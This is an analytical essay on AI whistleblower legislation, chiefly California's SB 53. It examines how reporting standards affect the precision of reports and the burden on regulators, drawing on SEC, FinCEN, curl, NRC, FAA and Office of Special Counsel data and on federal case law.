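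SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and forbids the Attorney General to reveal trade secrets in the annual summary. But the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and each recipient adds a risk of a leak. Before sharing them, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but the act doesn't require it to withhold anything.

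The act requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' reports about internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. It doesn't impose the same duty on the Attorney General for employees' reports, although an employee may describe weaknesses that the company left out. Legislators could fix this by extending the rule to employees' reports.

The federal bill has no rules on how recipients store or share what they receive. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the two measures, thinks the bill still protects employers' legitimate interests. But a company might reasonably want to know how a congressional office would store a description of its model's weaknesses.

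An employee can reduce the risk by describing the test results and telling the regulator where the company keeps the records, instead of copying files. The regulator could then demand the records it needed, and most of the secrets would stay on the company's systems.

This works only if the company keeps the records, and Erhart took files because he feared his bank would not keep them. SB 53 requires developers to keep whatever they redact from their published safety documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep test results they never publish. If it did, honest employees would have less need to copy files, which would make it harder for a dishonest employee to justify copying them.

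## How unfounded alarms use up a regulator's attention

A secure government office can keep an engineer's report away from competitors, but its staff still have to read the report and decide whether it is true. Critics fear that they will spend their time on unfounded reports and miss a real danger. The share of unfounded reports depends only partly on how careful and honest whistleblowers are.

### Why careful employees can send mostly unfounded reports

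Suppose a law protects 2,000 employees of AI companies. In one year 20 of them see a real danger, and half of the 20 report it. The other 1,980 see no real danger, but 2% of them report one anyway, because they are mistaken or want to protect their jobs. The regulator receives 10 true reports and about 40 unfounded ones.

Legislators then tighten the standard. The new wording deters most unfounded reports, but also some people who have seen a real danger.

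| | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 20 who report a real danger | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the other 1,980 who report | 2% | 0.5% |
| True reports | 10 | 6 |
| Unfounded reports | about 40 | about 10 |
| Precision | 20% | 38% |

Precision nearly doubles, and the regulator loses four genuine warnings.

Under the looser standard, four out of five reports were unfounded, even though 98% of the employees who saw no danger filed no report. Employees who saw no danger outnumbered those who did by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produced most of the reports. If only two of the 2,000 employees had seen a real danger, the looser standard would have produced one true report and 40 unfounded ones, a precision of about 2%.

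In general, suppose *d* out of *n* employees see a real danger. If a share *t* of them report it and a share *f* of everyone else reports a danger that doesn't exist, precision is *dt* / (*dt* + (*n* − *d*)*f*). Because a legal standard can't change how many real dangers there are, it can raise precision only by raising the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is 25 under the looser standard in the example and 60 under the stricter one.

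The four lost warnings matter less if other people reported the same dangers. If all 20 employees saw the same danger and each decided independently, at least one would almost certainly report it under either standard. But if only two people knew about it, the chance that neither would report it is 25% under the looser standard and 49% under the stricter one. A stricter standard therefore does the most harm when only a small team knows about a danger.

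### When a doubtful report is worth checking

A report is worth checking if the probability that it is true, multiplied by the harm that checking could prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes an expert two weeks and costs $12,000, and the alleged danger is just large enough to meet SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage. Suppose also that checking a true report gives the regulator a one-in-ten chance of preventing the damage. Checking a true report then prevents $100 million in damage on average, so the check is worthwhile if the report has more than about one chance in 8,300 of being true.

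When the stakes are catastrophic, the bar is therefore far below the two thirds of the Hamburg experiment, and a regulator should be willing to check many reports that turn out to be unfounded. In the example with 2,000 employees, the looser standard produces about 34 more reports than the stricter one. Checking them all would cost about $400,000, or $100,000 for each additional genuine warning, which is cheap if those warnings concern separate catastrophes.

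The calculation assumes that the regulator can hire another expert whenever a report justifies the cost. If it can't, checking one report means leaving another unchecked. Suppose the office has time for only 16 checks a year and can't tell good reports from bad ones before it starts. Under the looser standard, it picks 16 of the 50 reports at random and finds about three real dangers. Under the stricter standard, it can check every report and finds all six. The office finds more under the looser standard only if it can check more than about 30 of the 50 reports or pick out the promising ones in advance.

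An overstretched office might rank reports by probability multiplied by harm, but this favors whoever names the largest harm, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose an engineer sends a test log suggesting that a model helped with a biological weapon. Officials estimate a one in ten chance that the report is true and 1,000 avoidable deaths if it is, which makes 100 expected deaths. Another employee writes, without evidence, that a model is about to kill all eight billion people. If officials give that claim one chance in ten million, it comes to 800 expected deaths and ranks above the engineer's report.

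The officials have no basis for choosing a probability of one in ten million over one in ten billion, and at the lower figure the second claim amounts to less than one expected death. A ranking that depends on such a guess is useless. They would do better to rank reports by their evidence, and to count a claimed harm only as far as the evidence supports it. Under SB 53 they will have to do something like this anyway, because every protected report of a lawful danger has to allege a catastrophe, so the size of the alleged harm will do little to distinguish one report from another.

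### The SEC's two busiest tipsters

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects with their help, if the penalties exceed $1 million. It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and about 12,000 of them came from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, gives figures for the two earlier years that make it possible to separate their tips from everyone else's.

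| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

The total number of tips rose by more than a third from 2023 to 2024, entirely because of two people. The following year those two sent fewer tips, but the number from everyone else rose by about a third, so the programme has not levelled off in the way Carlton Fields suggested it might.

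These figures can't show how many tips were unfounded. Carlton Fields called the usefulness of the pair's tips "questionable", but its only evidence was the number of tips. The SEC complained that frivolous reward claims drain its resources, and barred five people for making them, but those claims are separate from tips and come after a case has succeeded. Dividing the 48 people who received awards in 2025 by the 27,000 tips wouldn't give the share of tips that were true, either. Awards often come years after a tip, and a true tip earns nothing if the penalties are too small or the SEC never brings a case.

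The number of tips also overstates the work involved. Once staff recognise that one person is sending 30 tips a day, they can handle them together, which they couldn't do with 12,000 tips from different people. Anonymous reporting makes this harder because one persistent employee could look like several.

SB 53 should attract far fewer reports than the SEC's programme, which accepts tips from anyone in the world and may reward them. SB 53 offers no reward and protects only certain employees. Even a programme with rewards can attract few tips. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has run one for violations of the money-laundering laws since 2021, although it has not yet invited applications for awards. It evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

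### Why banks report too much

In the same year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Banks and other financial firms must file one when they suspect a transaction is unlawful. The government can fine a bank that fails to report a money launderer, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers. One such report wrongly named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

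The economist Előd Takáts modeled the effects of these one-sided penalties in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and learn whether it looks suspicious, though the signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, but a report can't convey how suspicious the bank is. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

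Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of the laundering transfers and 90% of the innocent ones. It flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, about 8% of its reports involve laundering, compared with 1% of all transfers, so the reports help investigators decide where to look.

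The bank must also decide whether to report the 8,920 transfers it didn't flag, ten of which are laundering. Suppose the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. Each unflagged transfer then has about one chance in 18,000 of leading to a fine. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank saves money by reporting these transfers too once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million. It then reports all 10,000, precision falls to 1%, and investigators know no more than if it had reported nothing. A fine can also be too small to make the bank monitor transfers. If monitoring costs $1 per transfer, the bank saves money by not monitoring when the fine is below about $26,000.

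Takáts concluded that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more thoroughly and banks will already be more afraid of getting caught. Making reports cheaper to file can also lead banks to report everything, so Takáts proposed charging them a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

The American record up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing to avoid trouble, whether or not they found a transaction suspicious. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as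 prosecutors turning to other crimes, and Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same.

Later evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Moderate pressure can evidently make banks more attentive as well as more defensive. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which only excessive fines do damage.

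### What happens to 4.8 million reports

American banks and other firms have filed more reports every year since 2022, when the total was 4.3 million. In fiscal 2024, the ten busiest filers sent about 45% of all reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

No agency could investigate 4.8 million reports one by one, but the reports are useful because investigators can search them. In fiscal 2025, users ran almost 64 million searches of the data that financial firms file, which also include routine reports of large cash transactions. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, at least one filing concerned the main suspect. But FinCEN also reported that only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. Investigators usually had a suspect before they found the reports.

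An archive of AI safety reports could be useful in a similar way. If an engineer warned about a model's safeguards, an official could look for earlier warnings about the same model. After a disaster, old reports would help establish what the company knew. But to prevent a catastrophe, a regulator has to notice the warning beforehand, and it won't have a name from an earlier crime to search for.

The Treasury now wants fewer low-value reports. In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators published guidance that one official described as part of an effort to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Under the guidance, a transaction close to $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash automatically, is not suspicious for that reason alone, as Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains. Banks also do not have to review a customer again just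 because they have filed a report, according to the text published by the Federal Reserve. NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, confirmed that they do not have to record why they decided against filing. This matters because a bank that has to justify every decision not to report may find it easier to report.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that comes closer to Takáts's advice to reduce the fear of punishment. Under the rule, once a bank had set up a proper programme against money laundering, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). Neither rule was final by late October, and FinCEN's would take effect a year after it became final.

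These changes may not reduce the number of reports much. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the April proposal does not change the reporting requirements. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, has urged the Treasury to go further and raise the dollar thresholds for every kind of report. Banks also still have reason to fear penalties, since FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 and a record $125 million on a UBS brokerage firm in August 2026.

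SB 53 puts a similar pressure on AI companies, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and lets the state fine them if they don't. A cautious company might report every minor malfunction, and the state would then have trouble telling which incidents were serious. Employees don't face the same pressure, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill punishes an engineer for staying silent.

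Easy protection from dismissal could still give an engineer a one-sided incentive to report, as it gave the students in Hamburg. But a bank's report in Takáts's model is only a yes or a no, while an engineer can attach test results and explain how sure she is. Officials with that detail can tell a strong warning from a weak one, so many weak reports would do less damage than the model implies.

### AI-written reports about software flaws

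AI has made it much easier to write a report that looks detailed. One of the fullest records of the effects comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations on phones, cars and servers. Outsiders can report security flaws in it to a small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg.

In 2019 curl began paying for reports of real flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. For years more than 15% of reports were real, so the team checked fewer than seven for each flaw it found. In 2025 the team received many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of real reports fell below 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 to find one flaw. In the first three weeks of 2026 it received 20 reports, none of them real, according to Bugcrowd's *How lazy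 hacking killed cURL's bug bounty* (2026). Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

The number of reports fell at first. Stenberg could not be sure why, since curl had also changed the website where people submitted them. From about March the number rose again, but now most reports were good. By May the team was receiving more than one a day, double the rate of 2025. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that their quality was "way higher than ever before", and that the team had already confirmed 12 flaws with about half the time left before its next release. He was spending almost all his working days on reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

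So the team was more overloaded in 2026, when reports were better, than in 2025, when most were worthless. Every report takes time to check, but a true one also needs a repair, a test and a public warning. A regulator could fall behind in the same way if AI tools helped engineers find more real dangers, even though a larger share of the reports it received would be true.

About 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug that did not threaten security, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The post also reviewed 45 findings from an AI scanning tool, of which the team confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. An AI safety report could be wrong in the same way if an engineer correctly described a failed test but mistook it for a sign of catastrophe. The company would still want to know about the failed test.

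On 26 October 2026 curl began requiring people to report minor flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team keeps only serious flaws private. The team accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. An AI regulator couldn't safely copy this policy, because even a modest weakness in a model may be too sensitive to publish.

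Despite the overload, the team noticed its most serious report in a long time. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Tong's report included a complete demonstration that anyone could run. An engineer can sometimes supply something similar when warning that safeguards fail, such as the exact prompts that defeat them, but probably not when warning that a model might escape human control next year.

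Curl may be an extreme case. In data from HackerOne, which hosted curl's programme, reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that pay rewards, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that people came for the money, but that can't be the whole explanation if those projects paid too. But he also told LWN that many other projects had complained to him of the same problem.

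AI-written reports would probably be a smaller problem under a whistleblower law, because strangers can't claim its protection and employees risk their reputations. But AI could still increase both true and unfounded reports. Suppose that in the example with 2,000 employees, AI makes reports so easy to write that 60% of those who see a real danger report it, up from 50%, and 4% of everyone else reports, up from 2%. The regulator would get 12 true reports, two more than before, and about 79 unfounded ones. Precision would fall from 20% to 13%, and the work of checking would nearly double. If employees instead used AI to test their suspicions before reporting them, there could be fewer unfounded reports.

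## How many safety reports regulators confirm

Curl's team can run a program to see whether a reported flaw exists, but officials who receive a worker's safety report usually have to interview people and read records to check it. Some agencies publish how many reports they confirm, though each agency counts differently. These figures come closer to measuring precision than the outcomes of retaliation complaints do.

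### Nuclear allegations

The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates, "the validity of which has not been established". It received 261 allegations in 2024, about reactors, their suppliers and "materials licensees", which include fuel plants, hospitals and sellers of products containing radioactive material.

An allegation typically contains one to three concerns, and NRC staff check each one. From 2020 to 2024 they substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about materials. One likely reason for the gap is that some materials concerns are easy to check. For example, consumers have been reporting radioactive gunsights and similar products for sale online, and the NRC can look up whether the seller has a licence. Both rates fell in 2024, to 18% for reactors and 39% for materials, though some of that year's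 concerns were still open.

Many allegations don't come from whistleblowers. The NRC also counts claims by private citizens, suspicions raised by its own inspectors, and companies' reports of possible wrongdoing by their own staff. Companies supplied 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. They have often begun an internal investigation by the time they report, so their concerns may be true more often than workers' concerns. If so, the 22% overstates the rate for workers.

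Newer figures, which leave out the inspectors' suspicions, give a similar result. The site totals in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* add up to 737 allegations about operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists 81 of them as unresolved. Of the other 656, 129 (20%) led to a violation, an order or another regulatory action, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. These 129 allegations may involve fewer than 129 separate problems, because one action can cover several allegations about the same matter.

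The share varied widely between plants. Regulatory action followed 11 of the 18 closed allegations about River Bend in Louisiana, but only one of the 17 about Quad Cities in Illinois. Eight of River Bend's 11 fall in a single year, so several workers may have reported the same problem.

Safety reports are relatively easy to confirm in nuclear power because plants have detailed written rules and the NRC has resident inspectors who can check what a worker says. An official checking a warning about an AI model's safeguards would have much less to compare it with.

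### What a surge from one site can mean

The NRC treats a sudden rise in reports from one company as a possible sign that workers are afraid to raise problems with their managers, because people who trust their managers have less reason to go to a regulator. Critics of AI whistleblower laws would probably take the same rise as a sign of abuse.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews any plant with an unusually high number of allegations from people who work there, and it assumes that anonymous reports also come from workers. In 2024 the median operating plant had three such allegations. The threshold for a plant with two reactors is three times the median, so more than nine allegations led to a review. Two plants exceeded their thresholds. Allegations rose from four to 20 at Saint Lucie in Florida and from three to 11 at Quad Cities.

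At Saint Lucie, the plant's own employees made three quarters of the allegations. Ten of their concerns were about a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a belief that managers discourage people from raising safety concerns. Inspectors confirmed the problem in the operations department. The 12 people they interviewed in other departments felt free to raise concerns, though most hesitated to use the plant's employee concerns programme.

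A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems. Safety reports about the plant from all outside sources rose to 21 in 2024, then fell to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Managers may have fixed the problem, or operators may have stopped expecting the NRC to help. The follow-up interviews, mostly with operations staff, make the first explanation more likely.

At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found that the climate for raising concerns was adequate. Staff at both plants had also taken more concerns to their employer's own programme in 2024, so the NRC could not have identified which plant had the problem from report numbers alone.

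Aviation had a much larger surge that year. On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. From then to the end of May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) describes a rise of more than 500% in reports to the company's internal programme, Speak Up, in the first two months of the year.

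Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, thought the rise could be a sign of an improving safety culture. He told reporters he would have been a little worried if the number had not gone up (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The NRC usually suspects the opposite, but Whitaker had good reason for his view. He had asked Boeing's chief executive to send the FAA's hotline details to every employee, and the company was encouraging staff to use Speak Up, so more people knew where to report, and the accident had given them a reason to do so.

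Nobody outside the FAA can yet tell how many of the 126 reports were true. As of June 2026, the newest whistleblower report in the agency's list of *Reports to Congress* covered fiscal 2023.

### One aviation office, three confirmation rates

The FAA has an office for safety disclosures from its own employees and from people who work for airlines, manufacturers and other companies it certifies. The office received 154 disclosures in fiscal 2022, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023). Staff sent 70 for investigation and 35 to the agency's general safety hotline. They decided the other 49 needed no further investigation because they repeated an earlier complaint, did not describe a violation, or concerned a matter the FAA had already investigated.

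Investigators had found a violation in 15 of the 70 cases and no violation in 22. One case went through a company's voluntary disclosure programme, and 32 were unfinished. The confirmation rate therefore depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Disclosures | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything received | 154 | 10% |
| Sent for investigation | 70 | 21% |
| Investigated, with a finding | 37 | 41% |

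Critics could correctly quote 10% and advocates 41%. The 10% figure is provisional because some cases are unfinished, and it would rise to 31% if investigators found violations in all of them.

Four of the confirmed disclosures have the same date and nearly the same wording. In each, an FAA employee reported that officials had overlooked serious safety failings at a passenger airline. If all four concern the same airline, the 15 confirmed disclosures amount to 12 separate problems.

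The FAA's short summaries also include a few people who resemble the critics' weak performer. One mechanic blamed his mistakes and discharge on a lack of required mentoring. A technician said his employer had fired him for using a faulty gauge that his supervisor's boss had given him. The FAA found no violation in either case. Both men may have reported to contest a dismissal, but their accounts could also be true without describing a violation of aviation rules. A pilot who had lost a job over a problem with pilot records had just as clear a grievance, and the FAA did find a violation in that case.

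Figures for several years look worse for whistleblowers. Malone's analysis for The Seattle Times, *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, counted 728 safety complaints to the same office from 2020 through 2023. The FAA found violations in 8.5% of them and dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding. According to FLYING, an aviation magazine, the agency disputed parts of the analysis and said it investigates more complaints than Malone reported.

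An FAA spokesman told Malone that the agency discards some complaints because it doesn't believe the whistleblower risked their job by making them. That test is unrelated to the aircraft's safety, so the agency could dismiss a mechanic's report of a real defect because the mechanic's job was secure.

### Disclosures by federal employees

Federal employees can report wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. One of the six kinds of wrongdoing it handles is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is almost exactly the phrase in the federal AI bill. The office's record would be the best available guide to how such a standard works, but its annual figures don't separate safety reports from the other five kinds.

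The office decides, normally within 45 days, whether a disclosure is strong enough to refer to the head of the agency concerned. That agency then investigates itself. The office checks whether the agency's findings are reasonable and sends them to the President and Congress. The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Disclosures received | Referred to agency heads | Confirmed at least in part | Not confirmed |
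|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 45 | 29 |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 44 | 26 |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 34 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 30 | 17 |

Investigations often end in a later year than the referral, so each row mixes disclosures from different years. In 2025, agencies confirmed 30 of 47 disclosures (64%) at least in part. That rate is high for agencies investigating themselves, which suggests that the office refers only strong disclosures. In one case, employees of the federal mine safety agency revealed that the agency had listed active mines in Pacific territories as abandoned, which let it skip legally required inspections.

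Disclosures nearly tripled in three years, while referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year. Almost all the additional disclosures may have been weak, or the office, which had about 123 staff for all its duties in 2025, may be able to handle only a couple of dozen referrals a year, however many good disclosures it receives. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, holds the office responsible. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's analysis of the low referral rate and calls the rate a "stunning decrease in oversight", though it counts 27 referrals in 2025 instead of the official 23.

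Someone would have to reread a sample of the disclosures the office closed to decide between these explanations. If many were as strong as the ones it referred, the office has too little capacity. AI regulators could check their own closed reports the same way, which would take far less work than investigating all of them.

### Reports that companies call abusive

None of these agencies counts dishonest reports, but surveys of company reporting channels do, using the companies' own judgement. EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025) summarises a survey, led by a Swiss university, of 2,200 companies in six European countries and the United States. The companies considered 61% of the reports they received "relevant and substantial" and 10% abusive. The other 29% were presumably honest mistakes and reports too minor or vague to use.

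American companies called 11% of reports abusive, according to EQS Group's *Nearly 40% of Companies Have Experienced Organizational Misconduct* (2025). German companies called 12% abusive, according to the trade journal Compliance's *Whistleblowing Report 2025* (2025). Channels that accepted anonymous reports did not have a higher share of abusive reports than other channels.

EQS Group sells reporting software, so it benefits if companies believe that abuse is rare. Companies could overcount abuse if a manager calls an accurate but unwelcome report abusive, or undercount it if a skilled liar's report passes as relevant.

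The survey's definition of abuse is a bigger problem for testing the critics' worry. It covers reports meant to damage the reputation of a company or a person. An engineer who exaggerates a danger to keep her job may not have that aim, so her report might not count as abusive.

An earlier edition, *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer, 2021), used a definition that would include her, since it also counted reports with a "purely opportunistic background" as abusive. The survey covered 1,239 companies in Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland and still found such reports "rather rare".

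The researchers also asked whether a company's reporting office could temporarily protect a whistleblower from dismissal. About two thirds of the offices in France, Britain and Switzerland could, compared with just over half in Germany. If this protection attracted many opportunists, Germany should have had the smallest share of abusive reports, but it had the largest. Four countries are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways. Still, this is one of the few pieces of evidence from real workplaces on whether protection from dismissal encourages abusive reports, and it does not support the critics' claim that it does.

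Public bodies in Switzerland reported even less abuse. *Whistleblowing-Meldestellen in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Hauser, Bretti Rainalter and Stampfli) surveyed the federal government, all 26 cantons and seven municipalities in 2023. Their reporting offices had received 621 reports in the previous year and classed 60% as relevant, 38% (about 236) as not relevant and 2% (about 12) as abusive. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (2024), which commissioned the survey, nevertheless named misuse for other ends as one of the main risks for a reporting office.

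NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Vorfallmanagement Benchmark Executive Summary und regionale Daten-Highlights* (2026), from another seller of reporting systems, gives a median of 1.65 internal reports per 100 employees in 2025. As a rough estimate, an AI company with 2,000 employees would then receive about 33 reports a year. If 10% were abusive, that would be three or four, and most of those would probably concern colleagues' conduct, not catastrophic risk. A new law that protected reporters from dismissal could increase the number.

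A large number of internal reports may even be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied NAVEX's records of internal reports at American companies. They found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The reports may have let managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the study doesn't prove that the reports caused the difference.

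### Why a higher rate can be worse

A Swiss office can class a report as relevant without proving anything, while the FAA has to find a breach of a regulation, order or standard. The Special Counsel's 64% excludes disclosures it never referred. These figures therefore don't show that Swiss officials receive better reports than the NRC, or that the FAA's whistleblowers are less honest than the Special Counsel's.

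The confirmation rate also depends on who investigates. Boeing told Malone that its investigations over several years had found none of the public whistleblowers' claims about airplane safety valid, although some of the claims had led to improvements in its factories. Over a similar period, the FAA found violations after complaints about inspections at Boeing plants. Boeing's findings would give a confirmation rate of zero and the FAA's would give a higher one, even though both can be correct, because a company can break an inspection rule without making an unsafe plane.

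Strict screening can also make an agency look better while it finds fewer dangers. Suppose two AI regulators each receive 100 reports, 20 of them true, and can prove three out of four true reports that they investigate. The first investigates all 100 and confirms 15, a rate of 15%. The second investigates only the 16 most promising, 12 of which are true, and confirms nine, a rate of 56%. The second regulator has a much higher rate but has confirmed six fewer dangers, and neither rate matches the 20% of reports that are true.

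California's Attorney General could prevent this confusion by stating in the annual summaries of AI employees' reports how many reports the office received, investigated, confirmed and left unresolved, and how many separate dangers the reports described.

### Warnings that turned out to be right

Before the Boeing panel blew off, the FAA had closed investigations into problems similar to the suspected causes. Malone says these included missing documents and unqualified workers doing safety-critical work. He doesn't link any closed complaint to that panel, so the FAA may have judged each case correctly on the evidence it had and still missed what the complaints had in common.

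Josh Dean's warning is a clearer example, though it was his employer that failed to act on it. Dean worked at Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for the 737 MAX. He reported improperly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the rear of the cabin, and said managers did nothing. Spirit later fired him for missing manufacturing flaws during an inspection. In August 2023 Boeing announced that it had found improperly drilled holes in that bulkhead on some 737s, but said planes in service could safely keep flying. The stated reason for Dean's dismissal would have given people grounds to doubt his warning.

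## How the wording of a standard filters reports

Josh Dean reported badly drilled holes in one wall of one aircraft model, which an inspector could check for. Few warnings about AI will be so easy to check, so an AI whistleblower law relies heavily on its wording to separate informed warnings from guesses. Anyone can still send a report, but the wording determines which reports an employer may punish, and employees have to work that out before they speak.

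### What the employee has to believe

A good-faith standard protects anyone who sincerely believes what they report. A reasonable-belief standard also requires grounds for the belief. Neither protects a liar, so they differ only over sincere reports with weak grounds. For example, if a model's evasive answer about virology convinces an engineer that it has designed a new virus, only a good-faith standard would protect her report.

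SB 53 always requires reasonable cause, so it wouldn't protect an employee who reported without it, even if she happened to be right. The U.S. Senate bill might, because it covers information about an actual violation as well as conduct she reasonably believes to be one.

Illinois uses the looser standard in its general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the employee needs a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

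The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, requires a reasonable belief. The leading case on that requirement is the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, an education specialist at an Air Force base in Nevada, had criticised new quality standards for colleges teaching there as too burdensome. His supervisor moved him to another post for 120 days. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees, ruled for White because colleagues in similar jobs shared his belief that he had exposed gross mismanagement.

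The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviewed the Board's decisions, said that was not enough. It asked whether a "disinterested observer" could reasonably reach the same conclusion, given the essential facts the employee knew or could readily find out. The court added that the act is not "a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct".

This test partly addresses the complaint by California's trade associations that a danger standard is "inherently subjective". Many people on AI safety teams hold strong views about catastrophe, but under *Lachance* a whole team's alarm would not make a belief reasonable. The test also penalises carelessness, because an evaluator can't rely on an alarming result if she never read a note in the test log that the safeguards were switched off. But she doesn't lose protection just because other experts disagree with her, since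 the observer only has to be *able* to reach her conclusion.

Some of the reasoning in *Lachance* applies poorly to AI companies. The court presumed that public officials do their jobs properly unless there is "irrefragable" (irrefutable) proof that they don't, and a private company isn't entitled to that presumption. The court also expected the Board to consider the employee's bias or self-interest. Congress amended the act in 2012 to say that a whistleblower's motive does not remove protection. Even so, Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblowers with axes to grind are protected* describes a later case in which a judge, relying on a 1996 ruling, treated a report of a police officer sleeping on duty as a personal squabble and denied protection to the person who made it.

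An employee may also wait years to learn whether a report was protected. White's supervisor moved him in 1992, and the Federal Circuit was still ruling on the dispute in 2004.

### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

Congress has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" since 1978. A Senate report from that year explained that an engineer at a nuclear regulator who said a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who said the agency was not doing enough for the environment would not. An administrative judge still used these examples, along with the *Lachance* test, in an *Initial Decision* (2022).

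In 2003, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post and a congressional aide that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department fired her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected her claim because it viewed her warning as an opinion on a policy question about which reasonable people could disagree.

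In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board had used the wrong test, because someone can disagree with a policy and also reveal a danger that it creates. The court told the Board to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing help show whether a danger is specific, and severity helps show whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

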